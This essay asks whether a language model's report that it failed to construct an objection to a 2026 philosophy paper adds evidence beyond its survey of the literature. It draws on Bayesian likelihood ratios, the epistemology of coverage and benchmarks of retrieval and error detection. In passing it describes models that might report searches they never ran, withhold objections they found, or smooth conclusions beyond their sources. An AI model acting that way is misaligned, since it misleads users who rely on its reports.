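# Whether a language model's failed search for objections adds evidence beyond its survey of the literature

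## The two reports and the question between them

Suppose that a user gives a large language model a philosophy paper from 2026 and asks whether its argument faces a serious objection. The model replies that it knows of none in the literature, and that it tried to construct one itself and failed. The user must decide whether the failed attempt should raise confidence in the paper any further than the report on the literature already did.

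The exchange is invented, but it can concern a real paper, Levy (2026), *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, which defends the trust that laypeople place in experts. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that this trust is justified only if experts publicly answer objections to their views, including poor ones, because laypeople cannot tell the poor ones from the good. Levy replies that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the answer to it either, so Joshi's requirement would not help them. On Levy's own account, laypeople need not see the answers as long as they are justified in believing that "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by ..." That belief rests on three others: that experts take up the objections worth taking up, that they change their minds when an objection is good enough, and that news of the change would have reached the public.

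### What each report states

A null report is a statement that a search found nothing, and the model in the example has given two. The attributed null report is its statement that it knows of, or found, no serious objection in the literature. The first-person null report is its statement that it tried to construct one and failed.

The attributed report is false if the model knew of a serious objection, or had one among the pages it retrieved, and left it out. If some journal has printed a devastating reply to Levy that the model never came across, the report is true but the user is still misled, because the user cares about the literature and the report covers only what the model has seen of it. In the first-person report, the model claims that it tried to find objections and found no serious ones. That report is false if the model didn't try, or if it found a serious objection and withheld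 it, but not if it tried and missed one.

So both reports can be true of an argument that is badly wrong. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, illustrate the gap by asking whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the complete index of titles, the answer is no, but if it is missing from the top twenty results of a keyword search, or from a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown. When they tested three families of models on pairs of questions that differed only in how much the evidence covered, the models often treated partial coverage as complete. There is no complete index of objections to Levy, so a null report of either kind can at most make it more probable that no serious objection exists.

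Here a "serious" objection is one that, if understood, should considerably lower an informed person's confidence in the claim. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea. Raters scored 951 critiques, many of them of philosophical positions, for how central the attacked claims were and how far the critique refuted them. The product of the two scores is the share of belief that a reader who had found the position compelling should give up, so a product of 0.25 takes that reader from full belief to 75%. On a separate overall scale, a score of 0.5 means that a critique poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer, which is a reasonable threshold for "serious".

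The line between serious objections and others is blurred in practice. Four raters scored one critique of an argument that lack of money does not limit freedom. Their overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and a large disagreement remained after discussion. A model that found this critique could honestly report either a serious objection or none, depending on where it drew the line.

### How a model comes to know a literature

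The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these systems. They first collect and clean text from across the internet, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. During pre-training, a language model mostly predicts the next piece of a text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The model keeps these weights, not a library of the texts it has processed. It can often use them to restate a much-discussed paper, but often not an obscure one.

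In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples, on people's preferences between its answers, and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on whether an answer passes a check. This shapes how the model replies and improves its reasoning.

A finished product usually adds web access. In a "deep research" mode, the system plans and carries out many searches before it writes anything. It can fail to find the right text or fail to use what it finds. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) expresses the chance of a correct answer as the chance of retrieving the right text multiplied by the chance of using that text once retrieved. If a system finds a published reply to Levy eight times in ten and uses it in half of those cases, the user hears of the reply four times in ten.

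Retrieval depends heavily on what the system can open. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles containing the term "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles. The most successful tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. With the same prompt and underlying models, but with a university library login, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79.

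A language model's answer mixes text it was trained on with text from the web. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether open research questions had already been studied, supplied them with related papers, and then replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic. The share of answers that hedged, for instance by calling the question partly studied, fell by 47 percentage points where the model did not remember the missing paper, but by only 14 where it did. Because a remembered paper can still affect the answer after it is removed, "corpus" here means both the text a model was trained on and any text it retrieves while answering.

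Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. In it, a model can break a problem into steps, propose an answer, find a fault in it and try another. If a model does try to construct an objection to Levy, much of the work that people could inspect would be in its chain of thought.

### What the two activities share, and where they part

The model surveys the debate about trust in experts using what its weights retain of that debate and any pages it retrieves. It constructs objections using the same weights, and perhaps the same pages. It has no separate stores for recalling objections and inventing them. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually clear view of this shared material because its developers released the training data along with the model. The data included crawled sources, a collection of scientific documents, and a further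 mix meant to jump-start the model's reasoning. Because the data is public, chains of reasoning can be traced back to it. Surveying the literature and constructing objections probably also rely on the same standard for what counts as serious, so a model that sets the bar too high would be apt to dismiss published and constructed objections alike.

A survey can find an objection only if somebody has already made it and the model can reach the text, but a model can also construct an objection from parts it already has. Levy, for example, supports two of the three underlying beliefs by pointing out that laypeople have warranted trust in experts, and that they could not have it unless those beliefs were justified. A critic might say that this begs the question, because Joshi disputes whether that trust is warranted when objections go unanswered. A model could make this charge even if nobody had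 published it, because the same kind of charge appears throughout philosophical writing and the passage it applies to is in the paper the user supplied.

The charge may not be serious. Levy could answer that both sides want to explain a trust that people really have, and disagree only about its basis. A model that thought of the charge and accepted this answer could truthfully report that it had failed to construct a serious objection.

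The two activities may also miss different objections. A paywall can hide a published reply from a survey without hindering the model's attempt to construct objections itself. With a paper as recent as Levy's, training may have ended before anyone replied, so the survey depends on retrieval, whereas the model can construct objections from the paper itself. But a survey can find an objection that took a specialist years to work out and that the model would not have reached alone.

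### How much a report is worth

The usual measure of the strength of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio. For a null report it is the number of times more probable the report is if no serious objection exists than if one does:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if no serious objection exists) ÷ P(report, if one exists)

In an invented example, 100 of 200 papers face a serious objection and 100 do not. Asked about each, the model gives the attributed null report for 90 of the papers that face no serious objection and 45 of those that do, so the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 45, or 2. A user who picks one of the 200 papers at random has a 50% chance of picking one that faces no serious objection. If the model gives the attributed null report for that paper, the chance rises to 67%, because 90 of the 135 papers that receive the report face no serious objection. The odds rise from even to two to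 one, since the new odds always equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the model instead gives the same report for all 200 papers. The ratio is 100 ÷ 100, or 1, and the chance stays at 50%. However careful the report sounds, it cannot help the user tell one kind of paper from the other, because the model would have given it in either case. A report that the model gives for only 60 papers of each kind is equally unhelpful, because the ratio is still 1.

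Some language models make the same criticisms of many different papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted stock complaints in reviews of machine-learning papers, such as a call for more detailed analysis or for comparison with more recent work. Depending on the complaint, it appeared in a Llama model's reviews of 9 to 37 out of 50 papers, and in a GPT model's reviews of 0 to 8. No complaint appeared more than 14 times in 192 human reviews. An editor learns very little from a complaint that fits almost any paper and appears for 37 out of 50. Users would learn just as little from a model's reassurance if the model gave it as routinely.

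The second report should be weighed only among the papers that have already received the first. In the example there are 135 of these, 90 without a serious objection and 45 with one. Suppose the model then gives the first-person null report for 80 of the 90 and 20 of the 45. That report is twice as probable for papers without a serious objection, so the chance that a paper has none rises again, from 67% to 80%. This second factor of 2 is the added likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of the first-person report once the attributed one is known. If the model instead gives the first-person report for all 135, the added ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 67%.

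If the model gives both reports for exactly those 135 papers and neither for any other, each report has a ratio of 2 when measured separately. A user could easily multiply the two ratios and arrive at 80%, when the right figure is 67%. Multiplying the separate ratios is safe if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that, given whether an objection exists, one report does not change the probability of the other.

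### The argument that the second report is redundant

Suspicion of the second report starts from a common picture of what language models do. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), discussing whether models could follow shifts of opinion in a group such as physicists, calls them primarily retrospective, with outputs that reflect the distribution of views in the training corpus. Applied to the two null reports, the picture yields a short argument:

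1. The model's survey of the literature reflects its corpus.
2. The model constructs objections only from its corpus.
3. A report drawn only from material that the user has already counted adds no evidence.

Therefore the first-person null report adds no evidence to the attributed one. Its added likelihood ratio is 1.

Premise 1 is the least disputed, though "reflects" is loose. A survey can miss what the corpus contains, and its wording can differ from the model's own reading of the evidence. Zyskind tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and found that it judged 98% to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Those questions were about whether research was novel, not about objections to arguments, but an attributed null report is much the same kind of ordinary answer.

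Most of the dispute is over premise 2. If it means that a model can only work with what training and retrieval provide, it is close to a truism, and something similar is true of philosophers and their education. If it means that a model can produce only objections already in the corpus, it is a substantive claim about ability, and its defenders have to explain results such as the 70 counterexamples that models proposed to randomly sampled mathematical conjectures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026).

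Premise 3 is also disputed. When a mathematician derives a theorem from familiar axioms, colleagues learn something from the proof even though they already had the axioms. A defender of the premise can answer that a failed search produces no proof and shows only that a process using the same material again found nothing. The strength of that answer depends on whether the user, in accepting the survey, "counted" the whole corpus and everything that follows from it, or only the written objections that the model found.

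The argument also assumes that the model carried out the search it reports. If it did not, the second report might be worthless for a reason unrelated to the corpus. Refuting one of the premises would therefore not be enough to show that the second report adds evidence, because a model that can construct new objections might still end every assessment by reporting a failed search, whether or not it ran one.

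## What it shows that the literature contains no serious objection

### When silence is evidence

People often treat silence as evidence. Someone who has heard nothing of the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume that it is still standing. *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, contrasts this example with one in which the same inference failed. Goldberg told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend replied that this could not be true, because he would have heard about it by now. Poverty had in fact fallen, but news outlets had given it little attention.

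The friend lacked what Goldberg calls coverage. If someone would have discovered a fact, and a person would have heard about it by now, then that person's having heard nothing is a reason to think there is no such fact. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, take up the five conditions that Goldberg set out in a 2010 book. The person must have a source to rely on, the source must cover the topic reliably, it must have had enough time, it must not have reported the fact, and the person must be receptive to its reports. Pedersen and Kallestrup defend the unpopular slogan that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, provided that coverage holds. If a source supplies evidence for nearly every truth on some topic, and for few falsehoods, then a claim it supplies no evidence for is probably false.

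A user who relies on an attributed null report infers that there is no serious objection, on the grounds that the model would have mentioned one. This inference depends on coverage at two stages, since philosophers must have found and published any such objection, and the model must have come across it and reported it.

### Whether experts must answer in the open

Levy adapts Goldberg's idea to objections that a layperson has met, perhaps in a video, without seeing any expert answer them. The layperson may dismiss such an objection if justified in believing that experts take up worthwhile objections, that good ones change expert opinion, and that the change becomes public. On this view, the layperson may dismiss an objection even with strong evidence that experts never answered it, as long as they would have answered it had it deserved an answer.

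The opposing view goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. According to Levy, Ava Thomas Wright finds two kinds of warrant for scientific beliefs in Mill. Scientists have the evidence, and everyone else has only justified trust in scientists. That trust requires an assurance that scientists can answer any objection that might undermine their proof. Laypeople cannot tell which objections those are, so nobody may censor even the bad ones. Joshi's demand that experts answer in public goes further, and it also protects experts, who are laypeople about almost everything outside their own "sub-sub-fields".

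Levy replies that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the answer to it. This works well against the demand that laypeople see for themselves that an answer is adequate, but less well against the more modest demand that they see how experts respond to objections. Levy allows early in the paper that laypeople can assess an expert's track record and performance in argument, and they can observe that performance in public exchanges. Someone who watches an expert dodge the same question three times learns something about the expert, even without understanding the question.

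By Joshi's standard, a bare statement that no serious objection exists is worth little, and the model should list the objections it dismissed and its answers to them. By Levy's standard, a lay user couldn't judge that list. But the user could show it to someone who can, which is a good reason to ask for it.

Levy accepts that his position has a drawback. Whether a belief has coverage depends on how reliable the experts and the flow of news are, and the believer may be unable to check either. Someone who dismisses bad objections to good science may therefore be unable to tell their situation from that of someone who dismisses good objections to bad science. Null reports have the same drawback. A model can use the same sentence about an argument that philosophers have attacked for fifty years and about one that six people have read, so the user has to learn about the coverage from another source.

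### Where coverage runs out

Levy gives two examples in which a layperson cannot appeal to coverage. In one, a YouTube video says that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees Celsius, not between 2.5 and 4. In the other, a video dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to around 2500 BCE, when the accepted range is 1627 to 1600 BCE. Both examples fail the third condition. Experts might have accepted either claim without the public hearing of it, because the climate correction is too small for the media to report and the volcano is too obscure.

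A model with web access can fix some of this. It can look for specialist papers on Santorini even if no newspaper has covered the subject. For topics that specialists work on steadily and the media ignore, a model's survey may give laypeople coverage they never had before. But searching the literature well doesn't make the first two conditions true, because they depend on whether experts have examined the claim and responded sensibly to what they found.

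For an argument as new as Levy's, the first condition is the weak one. A serious objection would be in print only if a philosopher had read the paper, thought of the objection, written it up and got it past referees within months. This can happen, as it did when Joshi's paper appeared in November 2025 and Levy's reply came out in the same journal in 2026. But that exchange is known here only because the reply exists, so it doesn't show how often papers receive replies.

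*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough figure for the sciences. It sampled 2,066 research articles published in 2018 by leading journals that accept critiques, and found a critique linked from the web pages of just 39, or 1.9%. If a fifth of the sample, 413 articles, faced a serious objection, and all 39 critiques were serious, 374 of those 413 would still have no linked critique. The absence of a critique would then be only about 1.1 times as likely for an article without a serious objection as for an article with one.

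This understates how much criticism exists, because critics also write in other journals, later articles and books, and philosophers may well do so more than scientists. Even so, it is ordinary for an article to have no visible criticism, so the lack of it doesn't set an article apart.

### Four reasons for silence

A survey can find no serious objection to a claim because none exists, because nobody looked for one, because someone had one and did not publish it, or because the survey missed a published one. Only the first of these supports the claim, and the survey's result is the same in all four cases.

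If the literature contains no serious objection to a recent or obscure paper, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked for one. A similar problem arises in mathematics, where some conjectures are called "open" although nobody has ever tried to settle them.

Unpublished objections are harder to estimate. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi imagines three engineers who maintain a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know the same two reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break, and keeps quiet about it. Each engineer therefore counts two reasons against one and expects the dam to hold, but together they have three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold. A model trained on everything the engineers had written would find the two reassuring reasons and none of the others. Joshi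 points out that the social pressure that keeps people quiet also discourages them from looking for contrary evidence, so on touchy subjects a failure to look for objections and a failure to publish them tend to occur together.

Journal rules, as well as pressure, can keep objections out of the literature. Of the 330 journals that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 37% accepted no critiques. Among those that stated limits, the median length limit was 1,000 words and the median deadline was twelve weeks after publication. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. A critic who needs six months to find a flaw would miss most of those deadlines. Levy thinks coverage can survive some censorship, as long as experts have considered the censored objections and found them inadequate. But a model's survey can't include those discussions if they left no written record.

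These failures combine by multiplication. If a serious objection exists, the survey's detection rate, meaning the probability that it finds the objection and reports it, is

detection rate = P(someone has found it) × P(they published it, if found) × P(the survey reports it, if published)

If the model always gives the null report when there is no serious objection, the likelihood ratio of that report is 1 ÷ (1 − detection rate). The table uses invented probabilities for a famous argument and a recent one, for a user who initially assigns a 50% probability that no serious objection exists.

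| Argument and survey | Found | Published | Reported | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of no serious objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, mediocre survey | 95% | 90% | 50% | 43% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Famous, perfect survey | 95% | 90% | 100% | 86% | 6.90 | 87% |
| Recent, mediocre survey | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% | 1.06 | 52% |
| Recent, perfect survey | 30% | 40% | 100% | 12% | 1.14 | 53% |

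A better survey helps a great deal with the famous argument but hardly at all with the recent one. Even if a much stronger model reported that the literature contains no serious objection to a paper like Levy's, the user would learn very little from the report.

### Published objections that a survey misses

The quality of the survey therefore matters for older and better-known arguments, and several recent studies measure parts of it. None of them tested searches for objections, so their numbers are only a rough guide here.

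In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 expert-written survey articles about language models and checked how many of the papers cited in the surveys each agent retrieved. The best agent found 21%, and the best of three current agents in a later test found 25%. But experts' citations are an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that people cite their direct collaborators 2.5 times more often than the strongest automated rankers do, so some of the papers the agents missed may not have mattered much. It also found that a system that reads a whole paper and follows up its bibliography retrieves about ten times as much as an ordinary search. That should help a model that has Levy's paper, but the bibliography would not include replies to Levy, because they would have been written later.

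*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) comes a little closer to the search for objections, because its agents had to find papers that could inspire a new piece of research. About half of the target papers appeared in none of an agent's searches. The agents also discarded many targets that were among a standard retriever's top 100 results. One agent kept 57% of these in its top places, and a deep research agent kept 48%. In one case the agents' follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the targets. A search for objections could easily miss some in the same way. An old criticism of reliabilism, the view of justification that Levy's use of coverage relies on, might damage Levy's argument without containing the words "expert", "objection" or "coverage".

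Even when a search finds the right page, the model may not read it. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its ordinary web search. In 53.6% of its attempts, it opened no page and answered from the short extracts in the search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened no page and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

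Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models a fixed list of ten results for each fact, always including a page with the right answer. Search made all of them more accurate at checking claims, by 27 to 42 percentage points. But answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so this comparison doesn't prove that reading caused the difference. A test on 50 claims that named an athlete's former club gives stronger evidence. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted the old club 14 times when it had to find the page in the list, and never when the page was already in its prompt.

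Most of these facts are easy to spot, so error rates of a few percent may be less reassuring than they sound. The extracts gave the current answer for 39 of the 43 people who had died, but for only 5 of the 62 changes to American drug labels, which sit in long stretches of text. An objection on the ninth page of a philosophy article is much more like a change to a drug label. Some models also made errors when they were given the page. For example, qwen3-8b, a small model from Alibaba, still accepted the old club in 8 of 49 cases. Measurements inside that model showed that the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it at the end. If training has inclined a model to treat an argument as sound, a retrieved objection might lose out in a similar way, though nobody tested that here.

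Asking a second model to repeat the survey helps less than one might hope, because both models may fail on the same questions. For seven of the nine kinds of failure that Walters and colleagues examined, the models working from the fixed list were more likely to fail on questions that Luna failed with its own search.

### Objections that a survey softens

A model can also find and read an objection, yet leave the user thinking there is no serious one. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing", which means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion from many documents than they support. In one case, a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones advised against permanently freezing the parts that store old knowledge, even though the documents it cited contained evidence that freezing works.

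To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched the report's cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then compared each conclusion with the combined evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading. For each of the seven systems tested, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more on each of the four question sets. The share was 45% to 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

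The judge may be somewhat harsh. When a human annotator scored 73 of the same conclusions, the scores were within a point of the judge's 93% of the time, but the annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Most of the systems would still have a substantial problem if the rates were cut by that proportion.

The conclusion "the literature contains no serious objection" is especially prone to smoothing because it reduces many documents to one verdict, which some of them will usually support. Smoothing can also work against the claim. A model could equally inflate a disputed criticism into a refutation, and Zyskind's models erred on the side of caution when they made new research sound already studied. But a model may be particularly likely to side with the claim when it summarizes a published exchange. In the sample of Hardwicke and colleagues, authors replied to 44 of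 the 58 critiques, and 41 of those replies asserted that the original conclusions stood. A model that treated the author's reply as final would nearly always report that the objection had failed.

Again, part of the cause is that the models don't open what they cite. On one set of questions, Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When they gave both models the full text of those documents and instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing either the documents or the instructions alone reduced the share much less. So a user who wants an informative null report should ask the model to open every paper it relies on and quote the passage in each that counts most strongly against its verdict.

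## What it shows that a search for new objections failed

Someone who searches every drawer for a passport and doesn't find it can conclude that it is probably somewhere else, and a more thorough search makes that conclusion stronger. If a model reports only that it tried and failed to construct a serious objection to Levy's paper, nobody knows how wide the range of possible objections is or how well the model searched it. Philosophers of science have studied a similar case, in which scientists trust a theory because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none.

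### The No Alternatives Argument

String theory makes its distinctive predictions at energies far beyond the reach of any present experiment. Some physicists trust it anyway, on the grounds that nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether such a failure can be evidence for a theory, given that the theory makes no prediction about what physicists will think of. Their model has four variables:

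- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have not found an alternative that meets the same theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and predicts the results of certain future experiments.
- Y: the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them.
- D: the difficulty of finding one, which depends on the problem, the cleverness of the scientists and their resources.

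The argument depends on Y, the number of alternatives that exist. When Y is small, scientists are more likely to fail to find an alternative. They are also more likely to have the right theory already, because they have no perfect method for picking it out from many rivals. So a failure to find alternatives suggests that few exist, which suggests that the theory is adequate.

To turn this into a theorem, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger make five assumptions:

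- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure to find one says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Extra alternatives never make failure more probable, and extra difficulty never makes it less probable.
- Extra alternatives never make it more probable that the theory is adequate.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that might be the true one, the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy strictly more probable.

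It follows that P(T given F) is greater than P(T). To see why, let yᵢ be the probability that there are exactly i alternatives and dⱼ the probability of difficulty level j. Let tᵢ be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of failure with i alternatives at difficulty j. Then, summing over every i, j and k,

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

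Extra alternatives can only lower t and f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The last assumption makes at least one term positive. The result also holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

The theorem does not show how much the failed search supports the theory, and the difficulty of the problem can explain most of the failure. In an invented example, a theory has either no alternatives or three, with equal probability. It has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20% chance if there are three. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are three alternatives, scientists miss them all 30% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If they report finding none, the chance that the theory is adequate rises from 50% to 57.5%, while the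 chance that the problem is hard rises slightly more, from 50% to 59%.

### From alternatives to objections

The argument also applies to objections if Y is the number of serious objections to a claim, F is the model's failure to construct one, and D is the difficulty of constructing one. The user wants to know whether Y is zero, so we can drop T and the assumptions that link the number of alternatives to the adequacy of the theory.

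Van Basshuysen (2015) argues in *Dawid et al.'s (2015) No Alternatives Argument* that those assumptions beg the question. An empiricist, who thinks that only observations in a theory's own domain can support it, has no reason to accept that a theory with a hundred rivals is more probable than one with a million. The link between fewer rivals and higher probability could rest on the authority of the scientists who chose the theory, but that is more non-empirical evidence. It could also rest on giving every rival an equal probability, but that treats theories like lottery tickets.

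Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and the first five imply some background assumption. Ruling out the first hypothesis lowers the probability of the assumption from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen concludes that the other four hypotheses that imply it should fall slightly below 10%, even though they now have one fewer rival. But this counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out the first hypothesis raises each of the remaining nine to about 11%, and the four that imply the assumption already add up to 44%. The general objection is more persuasive than the example, since evidence that eliminates a rival could also count against the theory itself.

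Little of this criticism affects the first-person null report. By definition, a serious objection should lower confidence in a claim, so no further principle is needed to explain why the number of serious objections matters. The criticism applies again only if the user infers from the report that the claim is true. If someone guesses that a jar holds an even number of beans, a model will fail to construct a serious objection, but the guess still has a 50% chance of being right.

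The adaptation has other weaknesses. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger have in mind a scientific community that has searched hard for a long time, while a model may have searched for only a minute. They also assume that the difficulty of the search does not depend on the number of alternatives, which is doubtful for objections to published papers. Referees and colleagues tend to catch the easy objections before publication, so the serious ones that remain are likely to be hard to find.

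Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this independence. For objections there is also a more direct answer if the model never invents bad ones. It will then always give the null report when no serious objection exists, however hard the subject is. A link between difficulty and the number of objections can therefore weaken the report as evidence that there are none, but can't make it evidence that one exists. The relevant detection rate is the rate for objections that the referees missed, and that rate may be well below the rate for objections in general.

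### What one null report is worth

In the earlier example, half of the 200 papers face a serious objection. If the model never raises an invalid objection and detects 70% of the serious ones, 100 of its 130 first-person null reports are right, and a user who was 50% confident that a paper faces no serious objection should become 77% confident after such a report. If the model detects only 30%, 100 of its 170 null reports are right, and the user's confidence should rise to 59%.

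In general, if p is the starting probability that no serious objection exists and d is the detection rate, the probability after a null report is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Starting probability | d = 30% | d = 50% | d = 70% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 59% | 67% | 77% | 91% |
| 80% | 85% | 89% | 93% | 98% |

For philosophical claims, a low starting probability may be realistic. Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, lists theories whose defenders did not foresee serious objections that later philosophers raised. Saul Kripke raised objections to Bertrand Russell's theory of names decades after Russell proposed it. A. J. Ayer defended the verification principle, a test of whether a sentence is meaningful, in 1936 and again in 1946, and Alonzo Church published a serious objection in 1949. Mizrahi infers that present theories probably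 also face serious objections that nobody has thought of.

Mizrahi goes on to argue that answering objections does not support a theory at all, because there is always another. He compares this to drawing from an urn that holds one red ball and a hundred blue ones. If each blue ball is replaced after it is drawn, drawing blue balls never makes red more likely. This comparison assumes its conclusion, since it guarantees that the objections never run out. If they only *probably* never run out, a failed search is still some evidence that none remain. A user who starts out 10% confident that a claim faces no serious objection, and trusts the model to find 70% of serious objections, should move to 27% after a failed search. That is a real change, but the claim is still more likely than not to face a serious objection.

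Mizrahi's list also consists of theories that are famous partly because someone found an objection to them, so it can't show how common such theories are. It does show that able people can defend a claim for years without seeing what is wrong with it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger raise a related problem at the end of their paper. In science, the record of how similar theories fared in tests could help us estimate how many alternatives a new theory has. Philosophical theories have no such record, so the argument may hold in philosophy, but no one could say how strong it is.

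False alarms, which are invalid objections that the model presents as serious, need not change the strength of the evidence from a null report. Suppose that whenever the model has found no real objection, it raises a false alarm 40% of the time. With a detection rate of 70%, it gives the null report for 60 of the 100 papers without a serious objection, and for 18 of the 30 whose objections it missed. The number of null reports falls from 130 to 78, but 77% of them are still for papers without a serious objection. False alarms remove the same share from both groups, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 ÷ (1 − d).

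This depends on false alarms being equally likely whether or not a serious objection exists. If the model raises false alarms for 40% of the papers without a serious objection but only 10% of the papers whose serious objection it misses, the null report moves the user to 69%. If those two rates are swapped, it moves the user to 83%. The second pattern seems more likely, because a shaky paper gives a critic more to complain about. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for it. The paper used citations, awards and reviewers' scores to judge the strength of machine-learning papers, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 22 comments on the average weak paper and 16 on the average strong one. But many of the extra comments may have been correct, so this is only weak evidence about false alarms.

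### How often models find planted errors

To measure a detection rate, researchers need papers with known faults, which they usually make by planting errors in good papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to pick out the main claims of recent machine-learning papers and rewrite passages to undermine them. This produced 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, with the most important first. GPT 5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time, but it put the error first only 9% of the time.

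To keep the planted errors hard to find, the researchers discarded any that the model judged too easy or could find itself after planting them. Together with some smaller checks, this removed 93% of GPT 5's errors. In the final test, GPT 5 still found 31% of its remaining errors, all of which it had earlier failed to find. More lenient scoring in the final test accounts for some of this. Even so, a model can probably find more than it does in one failed attempt, so a user whose model reports no objections has good reason to ask it to try again.

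Later models and better procedures found much more. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and tested the most expensive models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 did best inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model check one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper. It found 71.6% of the errors this way, compared with 59.8% in a single request. With OpenAIReview, it found 85% of errors in experimental design, 83% of false claims, 70% of errors in reasoning and 47% of small changes to formulas. All six models together found 83.3% of the errors. The models ran without extended reasoning, so they may be capable of better results.

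Two newer studies give similar figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, which combines several models with software checks, did best and found 70.6% of the errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best and found 81.1%. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors.

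The detection rate depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Asked only for a referee's report on the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. With detailed instructions about what to check, Gemini found 51%. If these rates held for serious objections, a user who was 50% confident that none existed would become 53% confident after Gemini found none with the short prompt, or 67% confident after it found none with the detailed one.

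Small models that write ordinary reviews do worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted reasoning error, and counted an error as found if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system, also called ProReviewer, found 27% of the errors. Human reviewers are not obviously better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors.

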